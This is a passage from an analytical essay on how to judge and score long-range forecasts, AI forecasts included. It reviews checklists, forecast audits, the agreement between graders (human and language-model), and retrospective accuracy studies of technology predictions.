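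Kuusi leans towards breadth. He follows the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who thought that leaving out something important was a much more serious mistake than including something false. He also cites the oil company Shell, whose contrasting scenarios, on his account, prepared it for the 1973 oil crisis. But Shell is a single case that people remember because it succeeded, and we can't tell from it how many companies wrote scenarios and were still unprepared. Ackoff's argument does have some force when the danger is extreme, because a government might lose far more by failing to consider an AI disaster that happens than by reading about one that doesn't.

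However, readers can only take in a limited number of scenarios. Kuusi himself thinks a map for lay people should seldom have more than four, so someone has to decide which to leave out. If researchers validate the scenarios as a set, this decision matters more than any other. Outsiders in Kosow's case studies also found it one of the hardest things to trace.

Researchers could make the claim about the whole set testable by assigning a probability to each future and to "none of these". In the example with three futures, "none of these" would get 0.3, and a grader could score all four probabilities at the deadline. Some scenario researchers object that any particular course of events has an infinitesimal probability. That is true of a detailed story, but not of a broad class of outcomes such as "AI progress slows sharply before 2030".

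## Checklists and audits, and whether graders agree

A checklist breaks a judgement about quality into small questions that a grader can answer one at a time, using only the forecast. Graders have applied such lists to climate projections, forecasts of polar bear numbers and intelligence reports, and researchers have measured how closely some of those graders agreed.

### Hines's questions

In 1995 the futurist Andy Hines published *A Checklist For Evaluating Forecasts* to help readers judge the many predictions about the year 2000. He asks about the forecaster's credentials and possible bias, the method, the assumptions, the time frame and the specific projections. He also asks which trigger events would show whether the forecast is on track, and which new capabilities the forecaster expects. Here are the answers for two AI forecasts, the State of AI Report's "AGI 2027" and Kokotajlo's date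 for automated coding.

| Hines's item | "AGI 2027" | Automated coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies | A group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI |
| Method | None stated | A model that uses task length and uplift |
| Assumptions | Progress is fast enough | Among others, task length doubles every 4–4.5 months |
| Time frame | 2027 | Median of mid-2028 |
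| Projection | AGI, with no definition | An AI that can take over the coding at an AI company |
| Trigger events | None | New measurements of task length and uplift |
| New capabilities | None named | Automated coding |

A few minutes with the checklist are enough to see that the coding forecast gives a reader much more to examine. Hines didn't assign scores to the answers, so readers have to decide how much an author's bias should count against a well-documented method. His question about trigger events is especially useful for distant forecasts, because it lets a reader partly grade them before their dates arrive. If task length stopped growing in 2027, the mid-2028 date would already look doubtful.

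### Armstrong's forecasting principles

In the mid-1990s J. Scott Armstrong, a professor of marketing at the University of Pennsylvania, set up a project to turn evidence about which methods forecast well into a checklist of principles for what to do in given situations. Forty specialists in forecasting methods wrote the principles, 123 reviewers commented on them, and by 2007 there were 140. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, count 31 with strong empirical evidence. Others rest on common sense and stay on the list unless somebody finds evidence against them.

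Under one principle, forecasters should not use a model's fit to past data to guide its development. Adding variables usually improves the fit, partly because the model also matches chance patterns that won't recur. Armstrong's alternative is to withhold the later years of data, forecast them with the model, and compare its errors with those of a baseline such as "no change". A grader could apply the same test to a curve for the length of task that AI can complete, by fitting it to data up to 2024 and checking how well it predicts 2025 and 2026.

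Another principle is that forecasters should be conservative when a situation is uncertain, by moving the forecast towards no change or a long-established trend. Applying this principle could mislead someone grading AI forecasts. Todd's projections for 2026 followed the existing trends and still turned out too low, so moving them towards no change would have made them worse.

To audit a forecast, two or more people read the document and separately rate it against each principle, from −2 for a clear breach to +2 for full compliance. They can also mark a principle as irrelevant, or record that the document contains too little information for a rating. Then they compare their ratings, try to settle the differences, and publish the result.

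### The audit of climate forecasts

Armstrong and Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher at Monash University, carried out what they believed was the first published audit of this kind. They asked 240 people, mostly climate experts, which forecasts of global temperature were most credible. Of the 51 who gave useful replies, 31 named the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Armstrong and Green audited Chapter 8 of that report, which assesses the climate models behind the forecasts.

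They judged 127 of the 140 principles relevant, but the chapter contained too little information to rate 38 of those. They judged that it violated 72 of the remaining 89. They called 60 of these violations clear and 12 "apparent", meaning that at least one rater had doubts.

Green and Armstrong were the only raters. Both had helped to develop the audit software, and each spent about an hour on the ratings after many hours of reading. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so when they published. Their initial ratings averaged −1.37 and −1.35, but similar averages don't show that they agreed on individual principles. If one rater gives two principles −2 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and −2, both average −1 despite disagreeing about each principle.

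The number of violations is also a poor measure of how serious they are, because many of the principles overlap. Of the 60 clear violations, 23 concern the evaluation of methods. The chapter lost marks for failing to "use direct replications of evaluations to identify mistakes", and again for failing to "replicate forecast evaluations to assess their reliability". It also lost marks for omitting a cost-benefit analysis, although the IPCC leaves the effects of climate change and the possible responses to other working groups.

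Green and Armstrong concluded that claims of future warming deserved no more belief than claims of cooling, and recommended assuming no change until someone showed that another method did better. Armstrong also offered Al Gore a $10,000 bet that temperatures would stay about the same for ten years (spiked, *Decimation of the polar bear*, 2008). The Earth has continued to warm. Green and Armstrong may still have rated the chapter correctly, since a badly documented process can produce a correct forecast, but the warming is some evidence against ignoring a forecast because it received a low mark.

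### The polar bear dispute

The US Geological Survey produced nine reports to help the government decide whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species. *Polar Bear Population Forecasts* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2008) audited two of them and concluded that the first properly applied only 15 per cent of the relevant principles and the second only 10 per cent. The counts for the first report resemble those for the climate chapter. This audit drew a formal rebuttal.

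| Number of principles | Climate chapter | Polar bear report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 127 | 116 |
| Too little information to rate | 38 | 26 |
| Clearly violated | 60 | 41 |
| Apparently violated | 12 | 32 |
| Properly applied | 17 | 17 |

The 15 per cent is 17 principles out of 116. Without the 26 that the auditors couldn't rate, it would be 19 per cent, the same as for the climate chapter. In their count, a missing explanation lowers the percentage as much as a bad method does, so the result partly reflects how fully the forecasters explained their methods.

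The auditors' most useful findings do not depend on the ratings. For example, the report's abstract predicted the loss of two-thirds of the world's polar bears by mid-century, but one of its models gave an average decline of 17 per cent by 2050, and only 22 per cent even in the scenario with the least ice. The auditors believed that its authors had derived the larger figure informally from a second model, which gave probabilities for outcomes such as "smaller" and "extinct". Other readers can check a discrepancy like this, and the forecasters can explain or correct it.

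Seven scientists who had worked on the nine reports responded in *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"* (Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues, 2009). They said every claim in the audit was mistaken or misleading. They defended climate models as useful for forecasting, and attributed many of the supposed violations to the auditors' misunderstandings of the Arctic, polar bear biology or statistics. They also objected to the audit's method, calling the principles "too ambiguous and subjective" to be a reliable basis for auditing scientific work.

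One of the ratings illustrates this objection. Armstrong and his co-authors found it easy to decide that all nine reports violated the principle that forecasts should be independent of politics. Their evidence was a heading on the title pages that described the work as a strategy "to Support" the wildlife service's "Polar Bear Listing Decision", which they took as a sign of how the scientists understood their task. But supporting a decision can also mean supplying the facts for it, and Amstrup and colleagues insisted that the Geological Survey had been strictly independent of the decision.

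The auditors had answered some of these objections in advance. They admitted that many ratings were subjective but said that their separate first ratings largely agreed and that they reached consensus by the third round. When reviewers suggested that the principles did not apply to the physical sciences, Armstrong and colleagues asked for evidence and received nothing they considered useful. They had also asked the researchers who wrote the two reports to review the ratings and supply missing details, but the researchers refused.

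Agreement among three co-authors is weak evidence that the ratings were objective. All three had already criticised climate models in print, and a polar bear biologist might have rated the same pages very differently. Both sides also had an interest in the result. According to spiked, the State of Alaska, which opposed the listing, commissioned the audit. The rebuttal came from researchers defending their own work.

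### The intelligence standard

Researchers can test whether a checklist is too subjective by having many graders separately assess the same documents. They have done this with Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a standard that American intelligence agencies use. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in response to Congress, which demanded better analysis in 2004 after the agencies failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 and misjudged Iraq's weapons.

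Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, lists its five main standards: objectivity, independence from politics, timeliness, use of the available intelligence, and good "tradecraft". Tradecraft has nine elements:

- describing the quality of sources, data and methods
- expressing and explaining uncertainty
- separating evidence from the analysts' assumptions and judgements
- considering alternatives
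- showing why the analysis matters to its readers
- arguing clearly and logically
- explaining any change from earlier judgements
- making accurate judgements
- using visual material where it helps

Graders in the Director's office rate reports on these elements. They score most elements as poor, fair, good or excellent, using a detailed description of each level. They can't score the accuracy of a judgement about the future this way, so they record whether the judgement is unclear, conditional or unconditional. Their accuracy rating is therefore closer to a rating of clarity.

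*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether graders who use this scale agree. The 15 raters had research degrees in the humanities or were studying for one, and all had experience marking essays. They trained for two hours, practised on sample reports, and discussed their differences until they seemed to share an understanding of the scale. Each then rated the same 64 reports over four days without discussing them. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems. The raters used eight of the scale's nine elements, leaving out the one on changes from earlier judgements.

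The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports, as opposed to differences between the raters:

ICC = V(reports) / (V(reports) + V(raters))

Here V(raters) includes both the general strictness of each rater and the rater's disagreements with others about particular reports. If everyone gave each report the same score, the ICC would be 1. When k raters work separately and somebody averages their scores, V(raters) shrinks to V(raters)/k. If a single rater's ICC is r, the ICC of the average is therefore

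ICC of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single rater's intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.366, which researchers conventionally call poor. For 15 raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 15 × 0.366 / (1 + 14 × 0.366) ≈ 0.90, which matches the measured value.

| Number of raters | ICC of their average score | Conventional label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
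| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

What does an ICC of 0.366 mean for someone who wants to know which of two reports is better? If scores follow a normal distribution and raters are equally strict, two raters will put a random pair of reports in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.366)/π ≈ 0.62

Two raters tossing coins would agree half the time. If raters also differ in strictness, they will agree on the order of two reports somewhat more often than this, because a strict rater marks down both. Two separate panels of 15 raters would agree about 85 per cent of the time.

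Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters and advise extreme caution about grades from only one. Lee sorted the nine AI predictions alone, and Vasamo evaluated the Finnish technology ranking alone. Neither used the ICD 203 scale, so the 0.366 figure does not directly apply to their judgments. Lee also asked a narrower question than "Is the argument clear and logical?" He asked whether someone could settle a prediction from public material, so other graders might agree with him more often. Still, a reader should treat a single grader's mark as one opinion until others have graded the same document.

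Improving the criteria can raise reliability as much as adding graders. The graders agreed least about the use of visual material. Dropping that item raised the ICC for three graders from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of graders.

The raters also complained that they had to reward headings and boxes instead of good thinking. One said a report could score very highly without answering its assigned question. Another found that a report with an unexplained probability earned "fair", while one that explained its probability badly scored lower. Forecasters graded this way would learn to give probabilities without explaining them.

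The study doesn't show whether professional graders would agree more often. They have more experience, but real intelligence problems are also harder to assess than invented ones. The researchers also didn't test whether the highly rated reports were right. A companion paper, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman's *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that graders can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The ICC is evidence only for or against the first, since a panel that graded reports by their length could also reach an ICC of nearly 1.

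### Grading the reasons

Several of the ICD 203 elements also appear in advice from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded a lot of AI safety research. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), its researcher Luke Muehlhauser recommended opening a document with a summary that links to the supporting sections. He also advised writers to state which considerations matter most to their conclusions, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it, such as a careful review of studies or one conversation with an expert.

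Muehlhauser was advising writers, so he provided no marking scale, but a grader can turn his advice into questions. For a forecast of when coding will be automated, the grader could ask which input most affects the predicted date, and whether the forecaster measured or guessed that input.

Forecasting tournaments give people little reason to write this way. A founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch made this complaint in a 2024 essay, *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*. Organisers need many questions to find out who forecasts best, so most tournaments have at least 30. A competitor who spends ten hours on one question has less time for the others. Even in a project about whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, less than an hour and a half on each. The organisers then publish a probability, and most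 of the thinking behind it is lost.

The essay divides a rationale into facts, reasons and models. Facts should come with links to primary sources. To present reasons, the FutureSearch founder recommends a summary written jointly by people who began with opposite views. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander published eight such collaborations, and in four of them the two writers reached a shared conclusion. Models should let readers change the numbers and see how the conclusion changes. Professional forecasters predicted for Google DeepMind when AI will be able to copy itself and spread. By these standards, the founder finds their published forecasts "provocative but shallow".

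FutureSearch's founder has a commercial interest in the argument, because the company sells forecasts with visible reasoning. A commenter replied that rationales take effort to produce and that bare numbers are often enough. People use weather forecasts without studying the models, because the forecasters have a track record. Even without a track record, readers can use a number to see that opinion has shifted or that two people disagree. This is a good defence of bare numbers on subjects where forecasters get frequent feedback, but a weaker one for the arrival of AGI, where readers have no record of similar events.

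### Language models as graders

Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models to estimate the probability of AGI by late 2030. They gave the models a definition, conditions such as an AI running a multinational company for a year at record profit, and a base rate of 1 per cent. The estimates ranged from 3 to about 47 per cent. Each model then graded all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, which form a rubric specifically for AGI forecasts.

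| Aspect | What a good forecast should contain |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | A structured, documented rationale; non-trivial comparisons with similar events; possible catalysts and obstacles |
| Past evidence | A thorough discussion of the base rate; relevant past events and other forecasts |
| Uncertainty | A full examination of unexpected breakthroughs |
| Statistical model | An appropriate and sufficiently complex model; clear parameters; fair and reasonable values for them |

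Most of these criteria concern how explicit a forecast is, and none concerns whether it is clear enough to check against what happens or useful for a decision. The requirement for a "sufficiently complex" model also conflicts with Armstrong's principle that forecasters should keep their methods simple unless evidence favours more complex ones, so the same equations could raise a forecast's score under this rubric and lower it in one of Armstrong's audits.

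The grades averaged 4.2 out of 5, with graders' individual averages ranging from 2.7 to 4.8. The researchers report an ICC of 0.79 and call it strong reliability. But by the formula above, an average over 16 graders can reach 0.79 when a single grader's ICC is only 0.19. The rankings do suggest a lot of disagreement. Nine of the 16 graders placed the model that won overall, pplx-70b-online, in their top three, while others ranked it as low as 15th.

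Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the grades were correct. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can have the same biases and overlook the same errors, which raises agreement. Davide and colleagues mention a benchmark whose designers had to correct for a language-model grader's bias towards longer answers. Human panelists can share biases too, but a researcher can recruit people with different training and opposing views.

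A careful grader should question one step in the winning forecast. The model started from the 1 per cent base rate and reached 47.6 per cent. Its stated method was Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. That update multiplies the odds by about 90, from 0.01/0.99 to 0.476/0.524, so the evidence would have to be about 90 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. Another model used the same base rate and method but ended at 3 per cent, which requires a factor of only about 3. The graders were supposed to check whether such values were reasonable, but they still gave the winner an average above 4.

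All 16 models date from before the middle of July 2024, and newer ones might well detect this step. Their grades also may not predict accuracy. Qwen2's forecast of 15 per cent finished in the top three as well. If no AI meets the conditions by the deadline, Qwen2 will have a better (lower) Brier score than the winner, about 0.02 against 0.23. If one does, the winner will have the better score, about 0.27 against 0.72.

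## Scoring old long-range technology forecasts

Several groups of researchers have graded technology forecasts whose dates have passed or nearly passed. The accuracy rates they report for forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead range from 14 to 76 per cent. Much of this spread comes from how the groups chose and graded the forecasts, so the rates are a weaker guide than they seem to how far to trust a forecast for 2040.

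### Five attempts

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 45 had arrived in time. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 was "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that came true), 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet", 4 "Oops" and 5 "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. The judges gave some of their best ratings to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

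*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) looked for the features that accurate forecasts share. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), restricted to forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. It drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including reports by NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. Mullins's team could check 435 of them, and 152 of those had succeeded. Among the technology forecasts, 47 of 128 had succeeded.

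In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

The consultancy Arb Research scored forecasts from the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work because these writers were famous for entertaining readers, not for being right. Karnofsky reports the counts in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Leech (2022) summarizes the results for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluding that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

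| Study | Forecasts marked | Judges | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Eight experts | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Analysts at a consultancy | Event within the 30 per cent margin | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, at least ten years ahead | Analysts at the same consultancy | The same margin, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% |
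| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Ten Army scientists | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Arb, as reported by Karnofsky | 458, at least 30 years ahead | Arb staff and contractors | "Correct", leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% |

### How the marking rule changes the result

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain kind of robot in 2020, and the robot appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would mark the prediction true, because the technology existed by the deadline. Under the 30 per cent rule, the prediction fails because the robot came 15 years early and the margin is 7.5 years. This difference could account for part of the gap between 76 and 14 per cent.

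Which rule is better depends on who is using the forecast. A research manager deciding whether robots are worth funding loses little if they arrive earlier than forecast. But the same forecast would serve an official badly if safety rules had to be ready before the robots arrived, so the official would want it marked wrong.

The 30 per cent margin also grows with the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast has a six-year window, and a thirty-year forecast has an 18-year window. Mullins found success rates of 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. Because longer forecasts had wider windows, these similar rates don't show that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near future.

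Kott and Perconti also show how much a result can depend on the measure. The average score was 0.76, while 81 per cent of predictions were at least half right and 89 per cent pointed to an area with real advances and continuing investment. On that last measure, a prediction about a weapon that has never worked can count as a success if the field has advanced and research is still funded.

The two researchers rewrote cautious predictions as definite ones before they were marked. For example, "It is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" became "X will be available". A forecaster who hedged sensibly could then lose marks for a certainty he never expressed, or gain full marks for a guess. The paper also appeared in mid-2018, so the assessors marked the predictions about two years before the forecast period ended.

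Albright's scale has a different problem, because it mixes whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was. The rule is also severe if read strictly. A forecast fails if seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", because the average is 2.125. The judges disagreed most over loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

### The forecasts that nobody can mark

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record that Open Philanthropy could use to decide how much to rely on long-range forecasts. He examined the first four of these studies and gave seven reasons why we can learn very little from them.

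First, many old forecasts are too vague to score, though some can be checked against statistics. For example, a 1972 forecast said that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and a 1980 forecast said that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

Howard's clairvoyant could not settle either of two forecasts from 1964. The first was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the internet reached those numbers in different decades. The second was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count, or whether a chess computer would.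 A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, so the forecast is right on one reading and wrong on a more demanding one.

His second reason is that even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Mullins and her team found two sources to check this against, but they disagreed, and one counted people from the age of 15. Other forecasts in her collection concern the economies of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

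A grader who meets such a forecast can drop it or interpret it. Dropping it creates a selection effect, because the published accuracy rate then describes only the forecasts that were clear enough to score. Suppose a book contains 100 forecasts, a grader can score 40, and 30 of those are right. Accuracy is 30/40, or 75 per cent. If all 60 of the others were wrong, the accuracy of the whole book would be 30 per cent. If all 60 were right, it would be 90 per cent. In general, if a grader can score a share s of the forecasts and a share a of those are right, then

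s × a ≤ accuracy of the whole set ≤ s × a + (1 − s)

The 75 per cent is a fair estimate for the whole book only if the vague forecasts came true as often as the clear ones. They might have come true more often, since loose wording fits more outcomes, or less often, if the authors were vague about what they understood least.

The same calculation works for real studies that report how many forecasts went unscored. Mullins judged 761 of her forecasts specific enough to assess but lacked the time or information to check 326 of them. Her 35 per cent success rate covers only the other 435, so the rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20 to 63 per cent. No range can be calculated for Kott and Perconti because they didn't report how many forecasts they excluded. They left out statements such as "growing role of information" and whole publications that gave no clear date.

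For Arb's three writers the range takes in the ambiguous predictions and near misses that the published rate ignores.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Published rate | Possible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35–56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40–54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28–39% |

These ranges are fairly narrow, but they are wider for the predictions that matter most. Asimov's best figure is 83 per cent, for difficult predictions about technology with a definite date. Five of these were correct, one was incorrect and four were ambiguous. The figure leaves out the ambiguous ones; it would fall to 50 per cent if they were all counted as wrong and rise to 90 per cent if they were all counted as correct.

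Interpreting a vague forecast keeps it in the sample but lets the grader's guesses affect the score. Mullins's team recorded how much interpretation each check needed, and 41 per cent of the forecasts needed a moderate amount or a lot. One of the 1964 forecasts was that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka, which fits that description, had been in service since 1942, so the analysts assumed they had misunderstood the forecasters.

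Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it. A grader who finds only one of these predictions will give him a point or take one away, depending on which one it is. Arb's files covered about a third of the three men's nonfiction.

### Missing probabilities and missing baselines

Muehlhauser's third reason is that old forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so graders can't check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving a number. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation on their list of 100 was very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. He supports this reading with the book's second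 list, of 25 "less likely" developments, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Five-to-one odds in favour equal a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

If they gave each of the 100 a probability of 0.9 and 45 happened, their Brier score is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

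Somebody who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

Karnofsky draws a milder conclusion from the same book. He thinks people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. On this view, a reader can ignore the stated confidence and still learn something from the predictions. That seems reasonable, but only if the predictions were interesting, meaning that an ordinary well-informed person in 1967 would not have made them.

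Muehlhauser's fourth reason is the lack of a baseline to compare the forecasts with. The best baseline would be a poll from the time that asked educated people about the same 100 innovations, but nobody took one. Where figures go back far enough, a grader can extend the earlier trend and see whether the forecaster did better than that.

Mullins tried to set a baseline by calculating how often a random guess would succeed. She assumed that an event could happen in any year of a 59-year span and that the guesser picked a year from the first 36. Such a guess succeeds 21 per cent of the time. She reported that all seven forecasting methods in her sample did better than guessing.

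Her test doesn't show this, because it checked only whether any method did clearly worse than the 21 per cent expected from random guessing. None did, but failing to prove that a method is worse than guessing doesn't prove that it is better. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded in 10 of 58 cases, or 17 per cent, which is below the rate for guessing. The four other methods with reasonably large samples scored between 31 and 49 per cent, which beats guessing by more than chance would explain. Muehlhauser still does not find the random guess a convincing comparison, because many of the forecasts concerned population, where extending past trends in a straight line could have done better than picking a random year.

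Arb tried to rate the difficulty of each prediction directly, from 1 for things already generally known to 5 for a prescient prediction with no trend behind it. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the scorers rated difficulty decades later, when it is hard to remember how strange a phone with a screen for reading documents would have sounded in 1964. Karnofsky accepts that he has no clear numerical benchmark and that calling the forecasters' record "fine" is a judgement call.

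He also had a stake in the answer, because he had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, and sceptics had replied that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong.

### Why some forecasts did better

Muehlhauser's other three reasons concern what a reader can infer from the differences between forecasters. His fifth is that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Even for the best-known exercises, he found no sign that anyone involved in them later checked their accuracy. His sixth is that hardly any study could isolate the cause of a good result.

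Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 49 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for expert opinion, and she concludes that trend analysis is more accurate. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A different panel with clearer questions might have done much better. Accuracy also varied widely among the trend forecasts. In a NASA report, 19 of 28 forecasts were right, compared with 2 of 10 in a United Nations report on agriculture, so the subject may have mattered as much as the method.

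Forecasts about computing and information technology have tended to be more accurate than others. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for physical ones such as vehicles and guns. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and the trend continued.

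This is encouraging for AI forecasts that extend a measured trend, as Todd's did, but much less so for forecasts of AGI, which has no agreed measure to extend. Loose wording may also have helped the computer forecasts score well. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list, and it is hard to imagine how it could have been false in 2000 if a computer industry existed at all.

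The record of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is a reason not to expect too much from the pattern. Karnofsky reports that graders found about as many of his 1999 predictions for 2009 true as false. Of those for 2019, 52 per cent were plainly false, and the false and weakly false outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu, who graded several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

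The seventh reason is that past forecasters may be a poor guide to present ones. Muehlhauser's colleagues at Open Philanthropy had trained in calibration and knew to start from base rates, which should help them, though they wrote their questions quickly and often vaguely. Karnofsky argues that modern forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on evidence and counterarguments. He may be right, but none of the five studies measured effort, so we can't use them to estimate how much it improves accuracy.

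All five studies also ignore the technologies that forecasters failed to predict, which is a serious gap when a technology is dangerous. Kott and Perconti consider a missed technology as serious as a false alarm, since a country may first encounter it when an enemy uses it. A forecaster who names ten inventions, all of which arrive, gets a perfect score even if an eleventh, which he never thought of, does the most harm.

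### Political forecasts with probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by writing the questions himself. In his long study of expert political judgement, he asked forecasters to choose between answers that covered every possibility without overlapping, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he knew how often a random guesser would be right. As of Muehlhauser's 2019 review, Tetlock's published results covered few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts, because the rest had not reached their dates in time.

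Results for the longer forecasts came out in 2023. In the journal version, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

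*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores for these forecasts as AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the forecaster rated a random case in which the event happened as more likely than a random case in which it did not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On borders, the score was only 0.86 even for forecasts five years ahead, the easiest of the border tasks.

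These are the best results for any long-range forecasts in this section, and the forecasters achieved them by giving explicit probabilities on clear questions. However, AUC measures only the order of the probabilities. A forecaster who gave every future nuclear power a chance of 0.2 per cent and every other country 0.1 per cent would score a perfect 1, even though those probabilities would be too low to serve as a useful warning. Most countries are also easy to rule out as future nuclear powers. The paper suggests that the questions were probably easier than in other tournaments and the forecasters probably better. AI has lately changed much faster than borders do, so AI forecasters have no comparable reason to expect that most things will stay as they are.

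### Language models that read old forecasts

Grading old predictions by hand is slow. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting group Sage tested whether language models could do the rest. Spicer gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 a newspaper article by Asimov and told them to extract every prediction about technology. A model then scored each prediction on Arb's scale of 2 for right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 for wrong.

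Arb's readers found 14 predictions in the article. In the run that Spicer reports, the model's list matched 10 of them, and 7 of those 10 received the same score as Arb's. Of the four it missed, two concerned birth rates, which the model may not have counted as technology. It probably merged the other two, on a space station and a return to the moon, with similar predictions.

The agreement is promising but weak evidence. Seven matches out of ten predictions are consistent with a true agreement rate of anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Spicer picked a run he considered representative, after adjusting the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Arb's scores had been public since 2022, so the models might have been trained on some of them. Matching them also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Karnofsky, who paid for the scores, disagreed with some.

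Extraction may be harder to fix than scoring. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article across runs, even with its settings fixed for consistency. The newer o1 found between 12 and 17. This count affects the accuracy rate because it is the denominator. If an article makes ten predictions and only the five about space are right, a reader who counts each prediction separately reports 50 per cent accuracy. A reader who merges the space predictions into one reports 1 out of 6, or 17 per cent, even though both readers agree on the facts.

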